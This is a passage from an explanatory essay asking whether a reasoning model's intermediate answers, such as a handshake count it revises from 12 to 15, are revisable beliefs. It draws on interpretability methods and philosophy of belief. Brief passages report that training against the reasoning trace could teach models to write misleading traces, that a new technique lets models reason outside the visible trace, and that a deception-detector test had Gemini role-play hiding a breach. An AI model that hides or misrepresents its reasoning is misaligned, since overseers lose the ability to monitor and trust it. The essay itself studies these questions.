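# Whether an intermediate answer in a reasoning trace is a belief that can be revised

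## What a reasoning model writes before it answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. An ordinary one starts answering a question at once. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its working before it replies, sometimes in thousands of words. Researchers call this working a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and a detailed account of how it trained the model. Much of a reasoning trace looks like second thoughts. The model writes down an answer, adds "wait", goes over the calculation again, and sometimes reaches a different answer.

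If a person did this, we would say they had changed their mind. Whether a model has changed its mind depends on why it gave the first answer. It may have believed the answer, leaned towards it, been trying it out, or only produced the words that usually come at that point in similar texts.

### One token at a time

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To pick the next token, the model passes the question and everything it has written so far through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on steering and training, describes as representing the current context. From the last layer's activations, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight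 in Reasoning Models*, write this as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q)$, which is the probability of token $a_t$ given the question $q$ and all earlier tokens, under the model's fixed parameters $\theta$. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The trace ends when the model writes a closing marker, and the text after the marker is the reply.

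Because the software draws tokens at random, the same question can produce different traces, and a trace can state one answer without qualification even when the model gave another answer substantial probability. Suppose that after writing "the answer is", the model gives "12" a probability of 0.6 and "15" a probability of 0.3. The trace will most likely contain "12", with nothing to show that "15" was half as likely.

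*Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper on when models need to write out their working, explains that each position reads only earlier positions in the layer below, so in a single pass information can travel no more steps than there are layers. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token enters at the bottom layer on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the trace as working memory, which a model of this design must use when a task takes enough steps in sequence. But later positions also read the activations at earlier ones, so an answer could be present in the activations before the trace states it, or remain there after the trace has dropped it.

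This picture fits the models researchers have been able to study, which are mostly open ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. Not every new model will fit the picture, either. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual written sequence. A model that can work out more between one token and the next needs to write less in its trace.

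### Where the "wait" came from

The clearest published case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe starting from a base model, which had learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and applying reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs. In mathematics, an output earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, plus a smaller matter of format: a reward for putting the working between the right tags. The training method then compared each output with its group:

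$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and its advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that output. If 4 of the 16 outputs are right and we ignore format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right output gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6.

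The whole output gets the same reward, so if a trace gives a wrong answer halfway, corrects it and ends on the right one, training makes all of it more likely, including the wrong answer. Korbak and colleagues make the general point that such training does not supervise the trace directly and shapes it only by how it helps the model reach a rewarded answer. The reward is therefore not based on whether a line such as "the answer is 12" reports anything about the model's state, or whether a real check follows the words "let me check".

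Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run, and the traces grew steadily longer. DeepSeek-AI also counted ten words typical of reflection, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. At about step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum output length, and the outputs became much longer, so the extra room may explain some of the surge.

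Models showed signs of self-correction before reinforcement learning, which seems to have amplified the habit. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the same base model, given 500 mathematics questions before any such training, already used "wait" and "Aha" in its answers. Kim (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the working of several open models and found that even those not trained to write long traces often corrected them.

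DeepSeek's engineers also shaped the style of the R1 that the public received. They first trained it on thousands of example traces written in a conversational first person. Human annotators had rewritten some of R1-Zero's output in this style, and a language model had then rewritten more. R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun, while R1 more often uses "I". DeepSeek-AI concede that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects their own engineering. An "I think" in one of R1's traces is therefore partly a product decision. The smaller "distilled" models that DeepSeek released alongside R1, which appear in many later experiments, learned to write this way by imitating some 800,000 examples.

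Other developers train their models differently, sometimes by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for mistakenly letting its models' reasoning traces influence the reward, which could teach a model to write misleading traces.

### From 12 to 15

Take an invented case. Six people meet, and each shakes hands once with every other. How many handshakes are there? A reasoning model might write:

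> Each person shakes hands with 4 others. 6 × 4 = 24, and that counts every handshake twice, so 24 / 2 = 12. The answer is 12. Wait, let me check. There are six people, so each has 5 others to greet, not 4. 6 × 5 = 30, and 30 / 2 = 15. The answer is 15.

It then closes the trace and replies "15". Here 12 is the intermediate answer, which means the model states it as a candidate answer to the question before it stops reasoning. The final answer is 15, and the passage from "Wait" onwards is the visible revision.

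The 4, the 24 and the 30 only answer sub-questions, such as how many people each person greets. Replacing 4 with 5 is also a correction, but a model could make it without having stated how many handshakes there were. If the "wait" had come straight after the first sentence, before any count of handshakes, the trace would contain a corrected step but no replaced answer. The most famous "wait" may be an example. DeepSeek-AI print a trace in which R1-Zero breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The lines they print before it show algebra on the way to an answer, but not the answer itself.

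Real traces are messier, and anyone who wants to count intermediate answers needs a rule. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, count a sentence as an "answer proposal" if it contains an answer and the model could plausibly stop reasoning within the next couple of sentences. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" qualifies. "Maybe the answer is X" does not, and neither does a sentence that only asks whether X is right. They had a language model apply the rule, and about 89% of the sentences it picked out agreed with the researchers' own labels. The rule is narrower than the notion of an intermediate answer, since a hedged guess is a candidate answer too. It keeps the sentences that sound most like assertions, which are also the ones where talk of a change of mind is most tempting. (Most traces in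 their sample propose one answer several times over and never replace it, so the handshake trace is the less common kind.)

### Four readings of "the answer is 12"

On the simplest reading, the model believed that there were 12 handshakes when it wrote the sentence. Philosophers disagree about what belief requires, and researchers on language models often use the word more loosely. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) speak of a model's internal belief and track it through the answer they can read from its activations. This makes belief measurable, but it leaves open whether this is the kind of belief that matters for changing one's mind.

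12 may instead be a hypothesis, written down to give the model something definite to check. A detective who says "suppose the gardener did it" and then finds that he was abroad has ruled out a suspect, but she hasn't necessarily changed her mind, because she may never have believed he did it.

A third possibility is a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The model might in some sense be 0.6 confident in 12 and 0.3 confident in 15, even though its unqualified wording doesn't show this. The check then changes these credences, and it is hard to say how much they must change before the model has changed its mind.

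The most deflationary reading is that the trace is a learned pattern of text. In worked solutions, "the answer is" often follows a division, and in the traces that training rewarded, "wait" often comes next. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls such text "mumblings". As Quanta Magazine explains, he is suggesting that the text's meaning may be incidental to whatever reasoning took place. The same article cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a programmer who names a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" has begged the question of whether it understands anything. Calling a pattern of activations a "belief" could beg the question in the same way.

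These readings can overlap. People also learn the phrase "I think" from others, and they still use it to report what they think.

### The argument against a change of mind

The sceptical readings supply the material for a short argument:

1. A genuine change of mind requires an earlier commitment to a different answer.
2. An intermediate answer expresses no such commitment, because it is a mere pattern, a mere trial, or written after the final answer was settled.
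3. So replacing it is no change of mind.

A commitment to an answer, in this sense, is a standing attitude that guides later thought and is more than trying the answer out. The conclusion is narrow, because the check in the handshake trace could be the reason the model got the sum right even if it was not a change of mind.

There is a gap between the second step and the third, because step 2 is about what the sentence expresses, while step 1 is about what the model had. The words "the answer is 12" might be a pattern that expresses nothing, even though something else in the model was committed to 12. To close the gap, a defender of the argument has to show that no part of the model was committed to 12, which is much harder than showing that the sentence is unreliable evidence.

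The three grounds offered in step 2 also need different evidence. If 12 is a mere pattern, nothing in the model besides the words should be tracking it. If 12 is a mere trial, something may well be tracking it, but the model should go on to test 12 and not build on it. If the answer was already settled, 15 was in place before the model wrote "12". This last ground is hard to reconcile with the first, because a model whose final answer is fixed early looks committed to something, though to 15 and not 12, whereas people who call the trace a mere pattern usually doubt that its wording reveals any commitment. The three grounds also leave out provisional confidence. Someone who thinks the model was 0.6 confident in 12 can reject all three without claiming that the model believed 12 outright.

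### Looking behind the words

The trace alone cannot decide among these possibilities, so researchers use methods that go around it.

Forced answering means cutting a trace short and making the model answer at once. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut the trace after every sentence, insert the end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of a reply, and record the model's answer. In the handshake trace, a cut after the first sentence would show whether the model would already answer 12. A cut right after "The answer is 12" would show much less, because the model might just copy that line.

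A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, such as which answer the model will give. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built a simple probe for yes-or-no questions. They took the activations from just before the reasoning began, averaged them separately for cases that ended in "yes" and cases that ended in "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The result is a direction, and the more closely a new case's activations align with it, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

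Steering tests whether a model uses a direction found in its activations. The researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model is writing and checks whether its behaviour changes. The steered activations are $\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$, where $x$ is the original activations at some layer, $w$ is the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. Since any large push can disrupt a model's output, Cox and colleagues compared their direction with random ones of the same size. Besides changing answers, steering can make a model backtrack more or less often, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports.

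Such a direction's effects are easier to establish than its meaning. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, computed one from the activations of a base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it to a reasoning model built on that base made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model had no such effect. The direction was also active through much of the reasoning model's ordinary text, where no backtracking followed, and the researchers suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger a "wait".

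## What it takes for a model to believe an answer

To call a pattern of activations a belief that the answer is 12, we need some view of what beliefs are. Philosophers mostly use the word for something ordinary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case, whether or not one is thinking about it. Most adults believe that they have heads, though they rarely think about it.

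The entry distinguishes this standing kind of belief from the occurrent kind. In its example, Harry believes all year round that plaid ties are hideous, but the belief is occurrent only when the thought comes to mind. A line like "the answer is 12" looks like an occurrence, whereas a commitment would be a standing state underlying the line, even if it lasted only until the recount.

### Representations, dispositions and interpretations

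Philosophers who hold a representational account say that believing there are 12 handshakes means having an internal representation with that content, ready for use when the thinker draws conclusions or decides what to do. The account sets no minimum duration, so a model that met this description for two hundred tokens would believe the answer for that long.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that language models do represent the world. They locate the representations in the activations, which they describe as temporary states, unlike the lasting parameters. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. An Othello position changes with every move,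 so a useful representation of the current board has to be short-lived. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open the other half of the account, which is whether models have stable dispositions to act on what they represent.

Dispositionalists care less about what is inside the model. They hold that believing there are 12 handshakes consists in being disposed to act as if there were, which includes saying yes if someone asks whether 12 is right, relying on 12 in later steps, and accepting what follows from it. An experimenter could test this by stopping the trace after "The answer is 12" and asking how long the handshakes would take, one at a time, at ten seconds each. An answer of two minutes would fit a belief in 12, while two and a half minutes would fit a belief in 15. The disposition might vanish as soon as the model recounts, but dispositions can be brief, just as an icy road is slippery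 only until the ice melts.

Here again the model might only be copying the "12" from its trace. People also rely on their notes, and if they trust the notes, we usually say they believe what is in them. But if we say the same of the model, the disposition to answer 12 belongs to the model together with this trace. Without the trace, the same model might answer 15 straight away.

Interpretationists explain belief in terms of how an observer would interpret a system's behaviour. On Daniel Dennett's version, a system has a belief if crediting it with that belief, along with suitable desires and a degree of rationality, captures a pattern in its behaviour that would otherwise be hard to see. If a woman boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions, her behaviour makes sense once we suppose she believes a hurricane may be coming. A few hundred tokens of arithmetic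 contain less of a pattern. An observer would expect a recount whether they took the model to believe 12 and be checking it carefully or to be only trying out 12. Dennett and his fellow interpretationist Donald Davidson accept that two incompatible interpretations can be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. But Davidson also counts behaviour that a system is only disposed to produce, so an observer could restart the same trace many times with different follow-up questions and see which interpretation predicts the replies better.

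*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that all viable dispositional and interpretationist theories that leave out conscious experience imply that language agents have beliefs. A language agent is a system built around a language model, with additions such as a memory. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of the usual profile of a believer, and he treats something with only part of that profile as a borderline case. On his view, a model that relied on 12 for four sentences without any feeling of conviction would be a borderline case at best. Some philosophers add that believing an answer means treating the question as closed, so a model would not yet believe an answer it is about to check.

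### Four conditions on a belief-like representation

The usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly on a model. For instance, there is little point in offering it a bet, because it cannot collect any winnings. But researchers can see and edit everything inside it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation belief-like.

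*Accuracy* means that a probe's readings of the representation should be mostly correct on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. The condition applies to how the model marks claims as true in general, so a single false belief doesn't violate it. A researcher would first check that the probe classifies "7 is greater than 5" and many other settled claims as true before using it on "there are 12 handshakes".

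A probe's accuracy alone is not enough to show that a model believes an answer, because the probe can detect something that merely correlates with truth in the test sentences. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein found this when they re-examined probes that other researchers had built. The probes were right over 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were added.

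*Coherence* means that the beliefs a probe finds should be consistent with each other, stay the same when a statement is rephrased, and extend to logical combinations. A model that represents "there are 12 handshakes" as true should also represent "there are a dozen handshakes" as true and "there are 15 handshakes" as false. It should represent "there are 12 handshakes and Paris is in France" as true too.

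*Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe fitted to sentences about cities also works on sentences about handshakes. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly for practical reasons, since a representation that changed from topic to topic would be of little use to researchers. They concede that there is some evidence against uniformity in models. In one experiment, the direction that marked truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. If a model kept its candidate answers to sums in a separate format, it might still track the truth in some sense, but it would lack a single belief-like representation.

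*Use* means that the model draws on the representation when it produces its output, as one draws on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model which to take out into the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. In the handshake example, a researcher could push "there are 12 handshakes" towards false just after the model has written it. If the model was using that representation, it should become more likely to question the answer of 12 or less likely to build on it.

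None of these conditions requires a lasting state. The first three concern how the representation behaves across many claims, and they could all hold at a single moment. Use takes a little time, because the state has to be present when the model produces whatever it affects, but that could be the next token. Coherence and uniformity require the state to bear on other questions. A signal that only made the model write "12" next, without affecting its answers about whether there are 15 handshakes or how long they take, would fail both conditions, however strongly it drove the output.

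Herrmann and Levinstein considered stability over time as a further condition but left open whether to require it. Philosophers agree much less about how beliefs held at different times should fit together than about how beliefs held at the same time should, though Herrmann and Levinstein allow that it may be reasonable to require some stability within a single run. A representation of 12 could therefore pass all four tests and be gone before the recount began, in which case it would be belief-like but not the kind of commitment that guides later thought.

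### Truth as the standard of belief

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) assume that models represent things and ask whether any of those representations are beliefs. They argue that beliefs differ from other representations in what counts as a defect in them. For example, someone who isn't the head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake. But if they believe they are the head chef, its falsity alone makes the belief defective, even if it makes them more confident in the kitchen.

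A pre-trained model, which has only learned to predict text, then has no beliefs. Its internal states serve to predict the next token, and a state that misrepresents the world still serves that purpose if it leads to the right prediction. Even a detailed internal model of the world would not change this, since a false but simpler one might predict the text better.

If human raters reward truthful replies during further training, the training begins to select internal states partly for truthfulness, and truth can become part of their function. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models do not generally have beliefs, but that models may well have them if they are fine-tuned for truthfulness, take in the world through something like a camera, or learned from text chosen for its truth. They acknowledge the worry that raters can only reward what they themselves believe to be true.

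Reasoning models seem like good candidates because their training in mathematics rewards correct answers, but in a case like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model reaches the right result more often by guessing quickly and then checking than by working slowly from the start. The state behind "12" would then have been useful even though 12 is false, like the false but useful model of the world. By Hofweber and colleagues' reasoning, that would make it something other than a belief, perhaps a hypothesis. But when a trace keeps its first answer, as most of the traces sampled by Cheng and colleagues do, the state behind that answer also leads to the final one, and training does reward it for being true. Which of these matters more depends on how a particular model uses its early answers, and we can't tell that from the wording of the reward.

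Hofweber and colleagues also define how strongly a model believes a claim $p$. The researcher asks the model "Is it the case that $p$?", adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which it might assent, $as(p)$, and does the same for all the ways in which it might dissent, $ds(p)$. The model's credence is

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If the model gave a probability of 0.6 to "yes" or its equivalents, 0.2 to "no" or its equivalents, and 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence in 12 would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The definition captures only the beliefs that a model's answers reveal, and it would not work on a model that lies.

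They are more cautious about whether models can revise beliefs. The usual standard is to update credences on new evidence by Bayes' theorem. They doubt that this applies to present models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. The changes of belief they do discuss are ones engineers make by fine-tuning a model or editing it directly. A recount in a reasoning trace is neither of these, since it comes from the model's own working and doesn't change the parameters.

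### Quasi-belief, and a way to measure it

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-belief" that there are 12 handshakes if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists offer much the same condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new word. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, points out that he stays neutral on whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs. It also gives a reason not to stop at quasi-belief, which is that language models learned to reproduce human conversation, so imitation could instead explain any behaviour that looks like believing.

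However, a model does not acquire a quasi-belief just by writing a sentence. If it wrote that there were 12 handshakes and then answered every follow-up question as though there were 15, it would be a poor interpretation of its behavior to say that it believed the answer was 12.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a way to test this kind of interpretation with numbers. They suppose that, for each yes-or-no question, a model has a single hidden degree of belief $z$ between 0 and 1, and they check how well that one number predicts its replies when they put the question in different ways. The questions concerned whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. There were 500 cases of each kind and 16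 prompts per case. Three prompts asked how likely the thing was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds. For decisions they used the formula

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where $a = 1$ means taking the action, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted for each prompt, and $\text{logit}(z)$ is the logarithm of the odds $z/(1-z)$. With $\alpha = 1.39$ and $\beta = 2$, for instance, a model takes the action half the time when $z$ is one third and 90% of the time when $z$ is 0.6. Because $\beta$ must be positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely, as it should if $z$ is to deserve the name.

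Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from some of a model's replies and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. In the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full estimate. Weaker models were also more easily swayed by wording, and often needed more confidence before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet.

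This is good evidence that capable models have quasi-beliefs, at least about questions like these. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

Smolin and Wilder also looked at how reasoning affects the hidden number. They had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, write several separate stretches of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each stretch. They did not ask the models to settle on a number in the reasoning, so the later replies had less to copy. For a given case, the stretch of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities. Replies that followed the same stretch also generally predicted each other better than replies that followed different ones. They conclude that a model's beliefs evolve as it deliberates, and that it is sometimes useful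 to attribute those beliefs to an instance, which is the model together with the text in its context.

The experiment compares different pieces of reasoning about one case. It doesn't follow a single trace from sentence to sentence, so it doesn't show whether confidence in an answer such as 12 rises when the model writes it and falls when the recount begins. It does show that reasoning can shift a model's stated probabilities and decisions together, as we would expect if the text had changed a belief and not only the next few words.

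### Beliefs that move with the context

If there is a belief behind an intermediate answer, it should not change merely because the trace gets longer. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. Because a model may be inconsistent on ordinary benchmarks simply through being bad at the task, the study used multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so that only consistency was tested. Greater size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. Models with that training also made more logical errors, so the number of logical errors in a trace may be a poor guide to how steady the belief behind it is.

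Other experiments suggest that models change their answers too easily to have beliefs at all. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and that Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. One objection is that stated beliefs a conversation can change this much are just responses to the most recent text.

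Some of this movement is appropriate, since a person who reads a good case for the other side may reasonably move toward it. It is a problem when irrelevant text has the same effect. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models came closer to updating as the theorem requires when the prompt contained evidence. All the models in that study had pre-training only, and according to Hofweber and colleagues, such models generally have no beliefs to update. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) varied the surrounding text in ways that stayed on topic but had no bearing on the answer. Across 26 models and six benchmarks, the answers that shifted less were more likely to be correct. So some of the instability seems to occur where models do not know the answer, and one would expect a mistaken 12 to shift easily.

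Fragility may not stop an intermediate answer from being a belief, either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the stability of a believed claim $P$ as the fraction of claims $x$, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which $\Pr(P \mid x)$, the model's probability for $P$ given $x$, stays above the threshold for belief. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and there are four such claims. Given that Paris is in France, that handshakes are polite or that each handshake involves two people, the model's probability for the answer 12 stays at 0.6. Given that each of the six people has five others to greet, it drops to 0.05. The stability of 12 is then three quarters, though a realistic test would use many more claims. The measure applies only to claims the model already believes, so a low score means that the belief is unstable, not that it is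 absent. People have unstable beliefs too. For example, a man can believe his keys are in his pocket until he reaches in and doesn't find them.

### Whose belief it would be

A different objection is that the belief exists but isn't the model's. Chatbots write in the voice of an assistant, and perhaps only the assistant, a character, believes that there are 12 handshakes, much as Frodo believes things in Tolkien's novels. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats what chatbots say as make-believe. Dung and Thormann (2026) describe a range of related positions, on which language models only play the role of agents and do nothing intentionally themselves.

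A model's behaviour gives some evidence of whether it is role-playing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a test in which Google's Gemini plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini replied in the style of a thriller, even describing the agent's posture. After prompts of this kind, "You can stop roleplaying now" nearly always returned Gemini to its usual identity. But when told in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues suspect that the plain statement had changed what Gemini believed about itself.

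The line about 12 looks more like the Qwen case. Nothing in the handshake question invites pretence, and a model told to stop pretending would have no obvious reason to give up the answer. Pretence also usually involves knowing that what you say is false. Smith and colleagues mention actors and novelists, who knowingly say false things to people who expect it. For 12 to be pretence of this kind, something in the model would have to register that the answer was wrong while the model was writing it, and probes can provide some evidence of whether that happens.

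*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), which describes language models as simulators of many possible characters, raises a different reservation. A simple chatbot cannot check its words against the world and correct them, and this ability is central to belief in the fullest sense. The paper adds that the word "belief" applies more literally as systems gain ways to consult the world. A model that counts the handshakes again in its trace is only checking text against more text, but one that can run a short program to list all the pairs can check its count against something outside its own text.

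Others argue that the character is not fictional in the way Frodo is. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* notes that Frodo cannot respond to anyone, while a chatbot responds to our particular words. Drawing on Chalmers, it compares the chatbot to an online shopping cart, which is virtual but real. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) rejects two ways of denying that such characters have minds: that users are only pretending to themselves, and that a model with a mind is simulating a character without one.

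If the character is real, it matters how far it extends. Chalmers ties his quasi-agents to a single thread of conversation. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses two other candidates. An "instance-persona" is a stretch of one conversation in which the model keeps to one persona, and a "model-persona" is all such stretches across the model's conversations. An instance-persona could first believe the answer is 12 and then believe it is 15. The case of a model-persona might be stranger, because a model can answer the same question in many conversations at once, and some traces could be at 12 while others are at 15.

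On any of these views, the objection mostly moves the belief from the model to the assistant, the character the model produces. If the assistant believed there were 12 handshakes and then came to believe there were 15, it changed its mind, whatever else is true of the model. To deny that any mind was changed, an objector has to defend the stronger claim that the character has no beliefs outside a story.

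## Whether changing one's mind requires an earlier belief

The argument against a change of mind began with the claim that a genuine change of mind requires an earlier commitment to a different answer. People cross out one answer and write another for very different reasons, and the claim fits some of these cases better than others, even though it sounds true by definition.

### Five jurors

Imagine that five jurors each write "guilty" in their notes, later cross it out, and write "not guilty".

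Ann believed that the defendant did it until an alibi witness persuaded her that he didn't. Ben wrote "guilty" only because the foreman had asked for a first vote and he had to put something. He had no opinion until the witness convinced him that the defendant was innocent. Carla was never sure either way, but her credence in the defendant's guilt fell from about 70% to 30% after the witness spoke. Dev wrote "guilty" as a supposition, to see what followed. It implied that the defendant had crossed the city in five minutes, so Dev dropped it. Ella believed all along that the defendant was innocent. She meant to write "not guilty" but left out the "not", and noticed her mistake a minute later.

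Ann changed her mind, and Dev and Ella did not. Most people would say that Ben made up his mind rather than changed it, but Carla's case is hard to classify.

We can learn about as much from a reasoning trace as from the jurors' notes. Even a case like Ella's can occur, since a model that gave "15" a probability of 0.6 could still write "12" by chance. If it then wrote "wait" and changed its answer, it would be correcting something like a slip.

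### Revising a set of beliefs

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson developed the dominant formal theory of how beliefs change, called AGM after their initials, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). AGM represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, $K$, which includes everything that follows logically from its members. *Expansion* adds a sentence to $K$ and removes nothing. *Contraction* removes a sentence and enough others that the remaining ones no longer imply it. *Revision* adds a sentence and removes whatever would contradict it.

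Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, describes a database containing four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is in Europe. It follows that the bird is white. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one of the four statements must be given up, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

A formula known as the Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations:

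$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To revise $K$ by $p$, one first contracts it by $\neg p$ and then expands it by $p$. If $K$ did not contain $\neg p$, there is nothing to remove, so the revision is just an expansion. Ann's $K$ contained "he is guilty", so she had to remove that before adding "he is innocent". Ben's contained neither sentence, so he only expanded it. Dev's never contained his supposition, so contracting by it left his $K$ unchanged, and Ella's did not change either.

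The argument's first step predicts this pattern, but the pattern gives it little independent support. Gärdenfors defines a revision as the addition of information that is inconsistent with present beliefs, so a revision requires an earlier conflicting belief by definition. Ordinary usage is also looser than this definition. If the witness had only led Ann to give up her belief, leaving her with no view, she would have contracted her beliefs without revising them, but we would still say that she had changed her mind about his guilt.

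The AGM theory also fits calculation badly. If six people each shake hands once with every other, it follows by arithmetic that there are 15 handshakes. AGM treats anyone who believes the first statement as already believing the second, so it can't represent someone who believes the first but miscounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) reports a reply from the philosopher Isaac Levi, for whom $K$ contains what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they actually believe it. By commitment, Levi means something like an obligation, not an attitude that guides later thought. On this view, someone who recounts and corrects the mistake brings their actual beliefs closer to commitments they already had. That may be a good account of rationality, but it doesn't describe the change in what the person actually believed.

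Some theorists instead work with a *belief base*, a list of sentences that does not include everything that follows from them. A belief that follows from the list but isn't on it disappears when it loses its support. Suppose the list contains "each person greets 4 others" and the thinker derived 12 from it. When the thinker replaces 4 with 5, 12 disappears too, without the thinker separately deciding to reject it, much as in the handshake trace.

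With a belief base, the two steps of a revision can also come in either order. Someone can drop the old answer first and briefly believe neither, or add the new answer first and briefly believe both. Cutting the handshake trace just after "Wait, let me check" and forcing the model to answer there would give some evidence of whether it had already dropped 12.

### Four credences in one trace

Bayesians describe a thinker by credences, or degrees of confidence, rather than by a list of beliefs. When the thinker learns some evidence $E$, the new credence in an answer $A$ is the old credence in $A$ given $E$, or $\Pr(A \mid E)$. Reversals are updates like any other shift in credence and need no separate operation.

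Suppose we could read a model's credences at four points in the handshake trace, and that it gives credence only to the answers 12 ($A$) and 15 ($B$). The last three columns show what it believes if believing an answer means having a high enough credence in it.

| Point in the trace | Credence in $A$ | Credence in $B$ | Threshold: above 0.5 | Threshold: 0.8 | Threshold: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
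| After "4 others" | 0.55 | 0.45 | $A$ | neither | neither |
| After "The answer is 12" | 0.85 | 0.15 | $A$ | $A$ | neither |
| After "5 others to greet, not 4" | 0.40 | 0.60 | $B$ | neither | neither |
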